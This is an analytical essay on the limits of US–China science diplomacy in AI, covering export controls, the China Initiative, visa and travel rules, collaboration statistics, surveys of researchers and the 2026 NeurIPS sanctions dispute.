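# Limits of science diplomacy for AI under US–China technology competition

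## What scientist channels are and which rules restrict them

Science diplomacy means using scientific contact to improve relations between states, or using diplomacy to make scientific contact possible. The United States and China have done both since 1979, when they normalised relations and signed an agreement on science and technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent topic of this contact. Some researchers in both countries fear that advanced AI systems could help people build weapons, or could act in ways that their developers cannot stop. They hope that contact between scientists will lower those risks while the two governments compete for the lead in AI. That competition has also led both governments to write rules that limit the contact.

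A scientist channel is any regular contact between researchers of two countries, such as joint papers, conferences, visits or expert dialogues. Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track one means talks between officials. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) defines track 1.5 as dialogue that includes both officials and unofficial experts, and track two as dialogue among unofficial experts only. The first track-one talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. Unofficial dialogues on AI were already under way, though Xu and Sun observe that foreign-policy and military people made up most of the participants and that scientists and industry experts had little part.

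Scientists can do several things in unofficial talks that diplomats could not. They can share findings about risk. If a laboratory in California discovers that a certain kind of prompt strips the safeguards from a model, models at a laboratory in Beijing may well have the same weakness. Scientists can also align vocabulary. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree on a text and mean different things by it. Unofficial talks also let people try out ideas that no official could yet put forward, such as a limit on dangerous experiments, because both governments can disown a proposal that goes down badly. And each side learns what the other is doing, which may calm fears of a rival's progress if they are exaggerated, or confirm them. Xu and Sun add that scientists help to "depoliticize" a dialogue by keeping it on technical matters, but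 they give no case in which this happened.

### Why governments treat the contact as a security matter

Securitization is the process by which a subject comes to be treated as a matter of national security, which justifies exceptional restrictions. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School of international relations, whose members stressed that an official must present the subject as a threat, and an audience must accept this, before measures that would otherwise look excessive become normal. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* applies the term to research. On its account, American policymakers regarded open science as an advantage until the mid-2010s, because it drew talent to the United States as the centre of the scientific network, but afterwards came to regard the same openness as a weakness.

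AI attracts this treatment because much of it is dual-use knowledge, which serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. This includes safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both a customer-service program and a military planning tool, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to contain some of the biology.

Defenders of restrictions cite three risks. The first is espionage. In 2022 a US court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The second risk is military use. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China's government directs civilian universities and companies to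 support the armed forces, and a 2017 law obliges citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese co-author may therefore be unable to keep a result out of military hands, whatever their intentions. The third risk is lawful technology transfer. Much practical skill in AI never appears in papers, and people carry it with them when they visit, study or take a second post abroad.

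Chinese officials make a similar case in the other direction. They fear that engineers and start-ups will carry valuable methods to the United States.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, accepts that there are legitimate concerns in AI but objects to blanket measures. It argues that these measures rest on an outdated picture of China as an imitator and make the United States lose sight of work at the frontier. The espionage convictions support controls on company secrets and on people with access to them. They are much weaker grounds for restricting joint papers that anyone can read, so defenders of those restrictions have to rely on the argument about military links.

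### Chip export controls

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or services go to a foreign country or user. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed them on the most powerful AI chips and on equipment for making advanced chips. In 2023 it extended the list of equipment and refined the limits on what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip plants. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 changes.

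Since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on the buyer as well as the destination, so chips sold to a Chinese-owned data centre in a third country need a licence, just as chips sold to one in Shanghai do. In May 2025 the department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Because the department had moved the requirement into that rule, there was some doubt about whether it still applied. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement had applied throughout.

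The department has also loosened its policy on selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and safeguards against remote use by others.

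The remaining gap in the controls was that a Chinese company could rent American chips over the internet without importing any. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres count together. Centres that already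 served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipment.

None of these controls forbids two researchers to talk, but they restrict joint work in other ways, most plainly by limiting access to computing power. A Chinese group that cannot obtain the hardware an American group used for a large experiment will struggle to repeat it, and an American university has to ask its lawyers before offering a Chinese partner time on its own machines. Academic groups seldom use anything like 760 top chips, and the new rule concerns companies. It therefore mainly affects joint work with the Chinese firms that train frontier models, which are also the firms whose safety practices foreign scientists would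 most like to examine.

The rules on "deemed exports" affect conversation more directly. When an American laboratory reveals controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen who lacks permanent residence, US law treats the disclosure as an export to China, even if it happens in Boston. Published work and fundamental research intended for publication fall outside the controls. A seminar on a published safety method is therefore lawful, but sharing unpublished chip designs may need a licence. The rules on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have become looser. The AI Diffusion Rule created a licence category for some weights, which the November 2026 rule abolishes.

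The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send American technology without a licence. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped convene an AI safety dialogue with Western scientists a year earlier. The listing does not prohibit meeting the academy's staff, but any exchange of unpublished software or equipment with them may require a licence.

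### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 against economic espionage and trade-secret theft linked to China. Prosecutors soon turned to academics as well. They usually accused researchers of hiding Chinese posts, grants or talent-programme contracts when applying for US government money, and charged them with wire fraud or false statements rather than spying. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases under the programme. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

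The academic cases went poorly for the government in court. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury deadlocked. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022 because they concluded that they could not prove it. A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas, but the trial judge threw out three of the four guilty verdicts and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The best-known conviction that stood was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his Chinese ties and for tax offences. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement.

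The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, denied that prosecutors had acted from bias but conceded that grouping the cases under one country's name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias. Fraud and espionage remained crimes, and prosecutors charged Ding two years later without any such programme. The House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 in September 2024 to create a successor, but the bill died in the Senate. House appropriators took up the idea again in 2025. The initiative never prohibited collaboration, but it made joint papers and second appointments riskier because a mistake on a form could have more serious consequences. It continued to affect researchers' willingness to work with China after it ended.

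### Visas, grants and the science agreement

Visa rules determine who can attend a conference or join a laboratory. Presidential Proclamation 10043, of May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, but exempts undergraduates. The government has never published a full list of these institutions, so applicants may not learn that their university is on it until they are refused a visa. The proclamation has remained in force through two changes of administration.

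A broader limit, on how long foreign students can stay in the United States, is now before the courts. For decades they could stay for as long as their studies lasted. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security replaced this with fixed stays for students and exchange visitors, with a four-year limit for students, according to The Express Tribune's *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026). Beijing hinted at retaliation (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026) reports that Judge Dennis Saylor struck the policy down on 16 November 2026, calling it arbitrary and noting that four years is too short for many doctorates, and that the government has appealed. As of December 2026, the older system remains in place for now.

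Research-security rules attach conditions to federal funding. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires applicants for federal research grants to disclose foreign posts and funding, and requires universities with large federal research budgets to run security programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes, a category aimed chiefly at China, from federally funded projects. A provision in NASA's budget since 2011 forbids the agency to work bilaterally with China without special clearance. Most grant-holders can still legally write joint papers with Chinese colleagues, but the Quincy Institute notes that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party has attacked such papers as a security threat since 2024.

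The science and technology agreement between the United States and China does not cover AI, the field where the safety argument for contact is most pressing. It is the two countries' only formal instrument of science diplomacy. The original 1979 agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments signed a revised version that December, for five years. The revised agreement covers basic research between government agencies, and the State Department made clear that it leaves out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The Quincy Institute praises its provisions on reciprocity, data security and disputes, and would like to build a wider system of "smart openness" on them.

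### Chinese restrictions

China's measures fall most heavily on travel. Senior academics, managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields have long needed permission to go abroad. In 2026 officials extended the practice to private AI firms, starting with DeepSeek, a developer of leading Chinese models. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes top researchers being asked to hand their passports to their employers. By late May the practice had reached Alibaba and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that outsiders could not tell how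 many families it covered. All these reports rest on unnamed sources. They agree, but most draw on the same agency's reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The published law is narrower. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. People who commit illegal acts abroad that harm national security face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. In the state newspaper Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), immigration officials said that study and business trips are unaffected, and an unnamed police-university professor said that academic exchange is safe too. In The New Indian Express'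 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define such offences vaguely and that outsiders will learn how widely the rule applies only from cases.

Chong's worry has some force in AI, because China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has included certain AI techniques since 2020, and an engineer may not know where a technical explanation becomes a transfer. But the informal approvals probably matter more for scientist channels than the regulation, because they let officials decide in advance who attends a dialogue abroad, while an exit ban punishes a breach after it happens. Both the approvals and the regulation reflect concern about technology leaving the country. In April 2026 China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, and The Pioneer's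 *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) connects the travel rules to the same concern.

Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later measures, organisations must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and separate rules cover personal information. Since March 2024, organisations have been able to send data from academic cooperation abroad without an assessment if it contains neither personal information nor important data. This exempts most benchmark scores and published code, but it does not clearly exempt records of real conversations with a chatbot, which are full of personal details and are among the most useful evidence of how a model misbehaves. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law added to the risk by extending the offence to documents and data that bear on national security and interests, without saying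 which these are. Enforcement has reached AI companies. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was examining DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot AI on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Claude, an American model, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

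## What publication and grant records show

These rules make contact between American and Chinese scientists riskier and more expensive. Publication and grant records are the largest body of evidence on whether contact has shrunk as a result. Papers list their authors' institutions, so researchers can count how many papers have authors in both countries, and grant records show whose funding fell. Studies of these records seem to disagree. Some find that the two countries are drifting apart in AI research, and others find that each is still the other's main partner. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

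### Counts and intensity

The simplest measure of collaboration is the number of joint papers. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that the two countries produced more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair. NCSES, the US government's agency for science statistics, counted only 13,631 in the twenty years to 2022, also the most for any pair. Databases differ in what they include and what they class as AI, so a count means little unless compared with others from the same source.

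Two counts differ on whether joint US–China AI papers rose or fell in 2021. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, recorded a rise of about 3%. Stanford University's count fell from more than 10,000 to about 9,660, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, placed the peak in 2019. Raymond Perrault, who helped lead the Stanford count, said it was unclear whether the dip reflected late data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Joint work between most other pairs of countries had also dipped slightly.

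Raw counts also ignore how much more research both countries now publish. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that Australia's defence department helps to fund, corrects for this in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* with a measure called collaboration intensity:

I = C / √(R_A × R_B)

C is the weighted number of papers that researchers in countries A and B write together in a year, and R_A and R_B are the two countries' total outputs. The weighting favours direct collaboration, so a paper by one American and one Chinese author counts for more than a paper that also has three German authors.

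Suppose two countries publish 1,000 papers each and their joint output is 100. The intensity is 100 / √(1,000 × 1,000), or 0.10. Some years later, one country still publishes 1,000 papers, the other publishes 4,000, and joint output has risen to 120. The intensity is then 120 / √(1,000 × 4,000), or 0.06. Joint output has grown by a fifth, but intensity has fallen by two fifths. To keep intensity at 0.10, joint output would have had to reach 200.

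Intensity is the better guide to how much a typical researcher in one country works with researchers in the other. For science diplomacy, however, a fall in the raw number of ties is more worrying than a fall in intensity. A dialogue on AI risk needs perhaps a few dozen people who know and trust their counterparts, and their number does not shrink when China publishes more papers that do not involve them.

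ASPI's data cover more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part. Joint work between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and then declined, even before correcting for growth. After the correction, the intensity of collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations involving American scientists has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now. The United States is still China's largest partner, but others have gained. Saudi Arabia, for instance, rose from 46th to eighth among China's most intensive partners between 2005 and 2024. *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025) likewise found that China's domestic collaboration and its work with non-Western countries grew rapidly after the United States announced the China Initiative.

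ASPI attributes the decline partly to research-security policy. Its evidence is mostly that the decline began soon after the new policies did.

### Whether AI follows the same path

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science and Public Policy*, studied 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. Western countries led until 2009, and China had become a second centre by 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by what they call "strategic bifurcation". The peak phase is consistent with ASPI's turning point of 2019 but does not confirm the exact year.

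*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) describes an older separation. Using nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, the study compares how many papers each pair of countries wrote together with how many they would have written if partners paired up at random. The random figure for each year is the average across 500 random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partner countries and its actual total of joint papers. The study measures each pair's difference from that average in standard deviations.

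Since 2008, American and Chinese researchers have written more joint AI papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising. The number predicted by the random model rose faster, so by this measure the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s. The China Initiative came too late to have started this trend. The study's AI papers end in 2021, so it cannot show the effect of the chip controls.

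Rivalry may not explain the older trend either. Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers of AI research are mostly diverging from one another, even within Europe. Britain, Germany, France and Italy tend to collaborate more than the model predicts with smaller neighbours, but not with each other, even though prosecutors were not deterring French and German computer scientists from working together. Some of the distance between the United States and China may have arisen because both countries became hubs.

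Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's publications with a foreign co-author fell less in security-sensitive fields than in others after 2018. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, physics and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security rules were deterring researchers, the sensitive fields should have had the larger declines. Wagner interprets this as researchers keeping the ties that were scientifically most valuable and letting weaker ones lapse.

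The finding offers only limited reassurance about contact with the United States, because it covers partners from every country. Chinese computer scientists could have replaced American co-authors with Singaporean ones without changing the share. A share can also mislead when total output is growing. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18% because total output grew from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million.

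Wagner also compared the vocabulary of computer science papers before and after 2018 to see whether authors with Chinese affiliations had begun to avoid words that sound military. "Jamming" became about half as frequent in their titles and abstracts, although it grew almost fivefold worldwide. But "drone" rose far faster in Chinese papers than elsewhere, as did dual-use terms on average. "Facial recognition" vanished from the Chinese sample, but "face recognition" fell by a third both there and in the rest of the world. The samples, which Wagner calls preliminary, contain only a few thousand papers, so these changes could easily be noise.

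### The ties that remain

China is still the United States' leading partner in AI research. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes an analysis by the company Digital Science of papers from 2000 to 2024, in which China was the strongest collaborator for AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. This is compatible with the decline that ASPI measured, because a country can remain the largest partner while supplying a smaller share of the joint work than before.

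The most recent evidence comes from NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reported in January 2026 that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 meeting, about 3%, had authors at institutions in both countries. So leading researchers were still working together after three years of chip controls. One year's count cannot show a trend, and 3% understates the joint share of American or Chinese work because the total includes papers from neither country.

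Joint work on AI safety itself matters most for the safety argument. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examined the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

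AI safety is a small research field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 30% of the safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, and Chinese researchers were less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. The estimate uses a broad definition of safety, and it may miss some of China's work because it leaves out articles published only in Chinese. It still suggests that fewer Chinese researchers have a record in AI safety than China's share of AI research would imply.

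### Whether policy caused the decline

Papers appear long after the decisions that produced them, so a peak in 2019 does not by itself show that the China Initiative ended the growth. Wagner and Cai (2026) point out in *Network Evolution and National Interests* that researchers may have formed a partnership as much as five years before its results reach a database. Some of the papers missing in 2019 and 2020 would then reflect choices made before the initiative existed. For the same reason, the full effect of measures taken since 2022 may not have appeared yet.

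Wagner and Cai also offer a rival explanation for America's shrinking share of the world's collaborations: scientists elsewhere built direct ties and no longer needed an American or British go-between. They measured how often a country lies on the shortest path between two others in the global network of co-authors. The United States' score fell by about 80% between 2003 and 2024, and Britain's fell nearly as steeply. However, the United States kept its dominant position when Wagner and Cai took the volume of joint work into account.

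Other studies show a wider retreat from international work. According to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*, the share of NIH-funded papers with a co-author in any foreign country peaked at 34.1% in 2018 and fell to 31.9% by 2023. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of the journal PLOS ONE, found that the odds that a first author who was not a native English speaker had a native-speaking co-author were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2019. The decline steepened in 2023, soon after chatbots that can polish English became common, and the study suggests they may be part of the cause. A Chinese scientist who once wanted an American colleague partly for help with the writing may no longer need one.

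Economists and political scientists separate the effects of policy from such trends using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how a group affected by a policy and a similar unaffected group change over the same period. A general retreat from international work should appear in both groups, so any extra decline in the affected group is more plausibly due to the policy.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to scientists in the United States. The affected group had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group had collaborated abroad, but never with China. The researchers matched scientists on their pre-2019 field, career stage, funding, output, citations and several other traits, which left 6,926 with Chinese co-authors and 13,685 without.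 After matching, the groups were similar on every trait measured.

From 2019 on, the scientists with Chinese ties received on average 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. At the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Departures were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences, the fields in the sample closest to AI. Funding records don't show whether a scientist's application failed or the scientist had stopped applying, and Li and colleagues think both happened.

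Many of these scientists changed subject, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals each scientist cited with those they had cited earlier. Across the whole sample, those who moved furthest lost less money. In high-risk fields such as nanotechnology, sensors and digital hardware, however, moving was associated with even larger losses. It did not help scientists of Asian descent or junior scientists either. These comparisons are weaker than the main result because scientists choose whether to change subject, and those who do may differ in ambition or resources. Li and colleagues also classed a field as high-risk if an unusually large share of its scientists had stopped publishing, so the label partly reflects the damage it is meant to help explain.

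Evidence from medicine is consistent with this. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign money, and most of the resulting cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2018 the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer papers in the medical literature than the comparison group, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. Collaboration with other countries did not make up the loss. Citations may have fallen because the work became weaker or because other scientists became less willing to cite it.

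*Scientific Isolation?* (2025), the latest version of *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), compares 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. The American-linked researchers' citations fell by 6% relative to the European-linked group, and their papers in top journals fell by about 9%. They found as many new co-authors as before, but less distinguished ones. The comparison assumes that the new American policies did not affect European partnerships. If Chinese scientists who lost American partners competed for European ones, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. Aghion and colleagues note that Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect with a similar design.

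They found that the chance of an American-linked researcher publishing with a new or short-term American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of 24.5%. The chance of publishing with an American they had worked with for more than five years rose by 1.5 points. A dialogue that relies on senior scientists who have known each other for decades could therefore continue for years while the generation that should replace them never meets.

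### From these studies to AI diplomacy

The three studies make it likely that American policy after 2018 harmed scientists with US–China ties. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Jia and colleagues studied the life sciences and the other two studies pooled many fields, in which computer scientists are a minority. The harm in AI could be smaller, since companies pay for much of the leading research and the threat of losing a federal grant has less force there than in a medical school. But it could also be larger, because AI is more politically sensitive than most medicine, and Li and colleagues found the worst losses in sensitive fields.

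The pandemic is a bigger problem for this comparison than for most others like it. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, long after Europe had reopened, so scientists with Chinese partners lost visits that those with European partners regained. Comparing the two groups cannot remove the effect of that difference. Jia and colleagues address the problem best, because the decline in their data began in 2019, before the virus spread, and was larger in fields with more American–Chinese collaboration. But their estimates run to 2021, and those of Li and colleagues to 2023, so both include pandemic years.

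None of the studies can show which policy did the damage. The NIH letter and the China Initiative came three months apart, and stricter visa and disclosure rules soon followed. Aghion and colleagues say they use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions of 2018 together. So nobody can tell from these figures how much contact would return if Washington dropped one of its rules.

Joint papers are also an imperfect proxy for diplomatic contact, because many follow from migration. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) examined more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote about 54% of their later papers with American-based colleagues, against 3% for similar scientists in China who had not moved. For those who had moved the other way,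 the figures were 42% and 1%. A joint paper may therefore record a former student still working with an old supervisor, even if neither has ever discussed AI risk or met an official. Databases also miss private conversations that change how a laboratory tests its models and, as Wagner observes, partnerships that fear prevented from forming. The migration figures suggest that visa rules matter for future joint work, because scientists who never move will probably never form these ties.

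AlShebli and colleagues also found that joint AI papers are cited more in their first two years than papers that either country's researchers write without the other. They conclude that science would gain from more collaboration. But selection bias could explain some of the difference, because strong researchers attract foreign partners and would have drawn many citations anyway, and matching on past record cannot capture everything that makes a project promising. A joint paper also has a ready audience in two countries, which raises citations without making the science better. The studies of the 2018 restrictions partly address the selection problem because they follow the same people before and after contact became harder, and they found that citations fell in both countries. They support the claim that collaboration helps research in general, but they do not measure how much of the apparent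 gain in AI is real or whether any of it makes the technology safer.

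## What surveys, incidents and technical reviews show about researchers' caution

Surveys and individual accounts can reveal some of the caution that publication databases miss. They suggest a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid lawful activity for fear of suspicion or punishment.

Such caution makes sense for the individual. One more joint paper brings a small benefit, whereas a scientist under investigation can lose a grant and a job and face years of legal fees, even if acquitted. Anming Hu lost his university post well before a judge cleared him. Scientists who cannot tell exactly what the law prohibits will also avoid some work that is legal. University compliance offices and conference organisers have a similar incentive, because people will blame them for a breach but not for a collaboration that never began.

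### Surveys and personal accounts

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues reported the best-known survey in *Caught in the Crossfire* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). The 1,304 respondents were scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they answered questions about how safe and welcome they felt, whether working with China worried them, and whether they planned to apply for federal money or to leave the country.

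Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. About 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again, most commonly because they feared making a mistake on a form. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Fear of conducting research was more common among engineers and computer scientists, who include most AI researchers.

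These shares do not necessarily hold for all Chinese American scientists. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for such scientists, ran the survey, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen and ended the China Initiative while answers were still coming in, so the survey measured fear near its height. Respondents also felt "unsafe" for different reasons, including anti-Asian violence as well as government investigations. Still, even if nobody outside the sample was afraid, some 550 professors were afraid to do research and nearly 850 worried about working with China.

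Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021) includes a comparison group, which Xie and colleagues did not have. It reports a survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at American research universities in the summer of 2021. About 51% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about surveillance by the US government, compared with 12% of the others.

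Neither survey can establish how fear affected researchers' behaviour. A professor who worries about collaborating with China may continue anyway, and one who stops may have lost interest in the project. The studies of grants and co-authorship track behaviour but not motives, so the two kinds of evidence are stronger together. There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers in either country, and none of this size since the China Initiative ended. Respondents in China might also not answer such a survey frankly.

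More recent evidence comes from interviews. In April 2026 Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who had handled communications for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The magazine also quoted an unnamed computer science professor at a leading public university, who was wary of contact with Chinese counterparts even though his own research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. He added that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

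Ren also said that he saw very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. WIRED found many joint papers at the conference he had helped to run, so this cannot be right for the field as a whole. An interview like this is good evidence of why one researcher holds back, but poor evidence of how many others do.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Organisations can be overcautious too, as NeurIPS was in March 2026. The conference's foundation is based in San Diego and must obey American sanctions wherever the meeting takes place. On 23 March it told authors in a handbook that it could not review or publish work from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

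The tool searches several lists with very different legal effects. Only one of them bound the conference, the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is largely made up of terrorist groups, drug traffickers and people or companies tied to hostile governments. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on it. The tool also covers a list of Chinese companies with alleged military or surveillance ties, including Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. That list only stops Americans from trading in the companies' shares and does not restrict peer review. By linking to the tool, the organisers appeared to exclude every company on both lists, along with anyone who had written a paper with their staff.

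The news outlet Caixin Global (2026) also confused the lists when it reported on 26 March that the conference would bar organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list and that this would affect several Chinese technology companies.

The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. According to 中国侨网, it called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if the organisers did not correct the policy. The threat mattered because Chinese universities use the list when deciding promotions. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members, as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports. Some researchers elsewhere joined in, including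 Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no tie to any listed institution. She announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". CAST's *Statement* (2026) announced that the association would stop taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the funds on other conferences. It would also no longer accept the conference's papers as representative achievements when scholars applied for CAST projects, except that it would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly.

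The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed the error on miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. It replaced the link, clarified the text, and said the policy now matched its past practice and that of other scientific societies.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body based in New York, made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. It lifted the ban within days of the news breaking, once the department had clarified the rules. In both cases the organisation read the law too broadly and quickly reversed its decision. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should also say whether it has ever asked OFAC for an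 exemption for sanctioned institutions. OFAC has shown some leniency before. In 2004 it reversed a ruling under which journals would have needed its permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

### Whether the boycott lasted

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. The Wire China found in April that it was still refusing to count the papers, and there is no sign that it reversed this before the conference. The federation's threat applied only if NeurIPS kept the policy, and the federation probably never carried it out. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list of the federation's recommended conferences, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, still puts NeurIPS 2026 in the top rank, but this is weak evidence because the page may be out of date.

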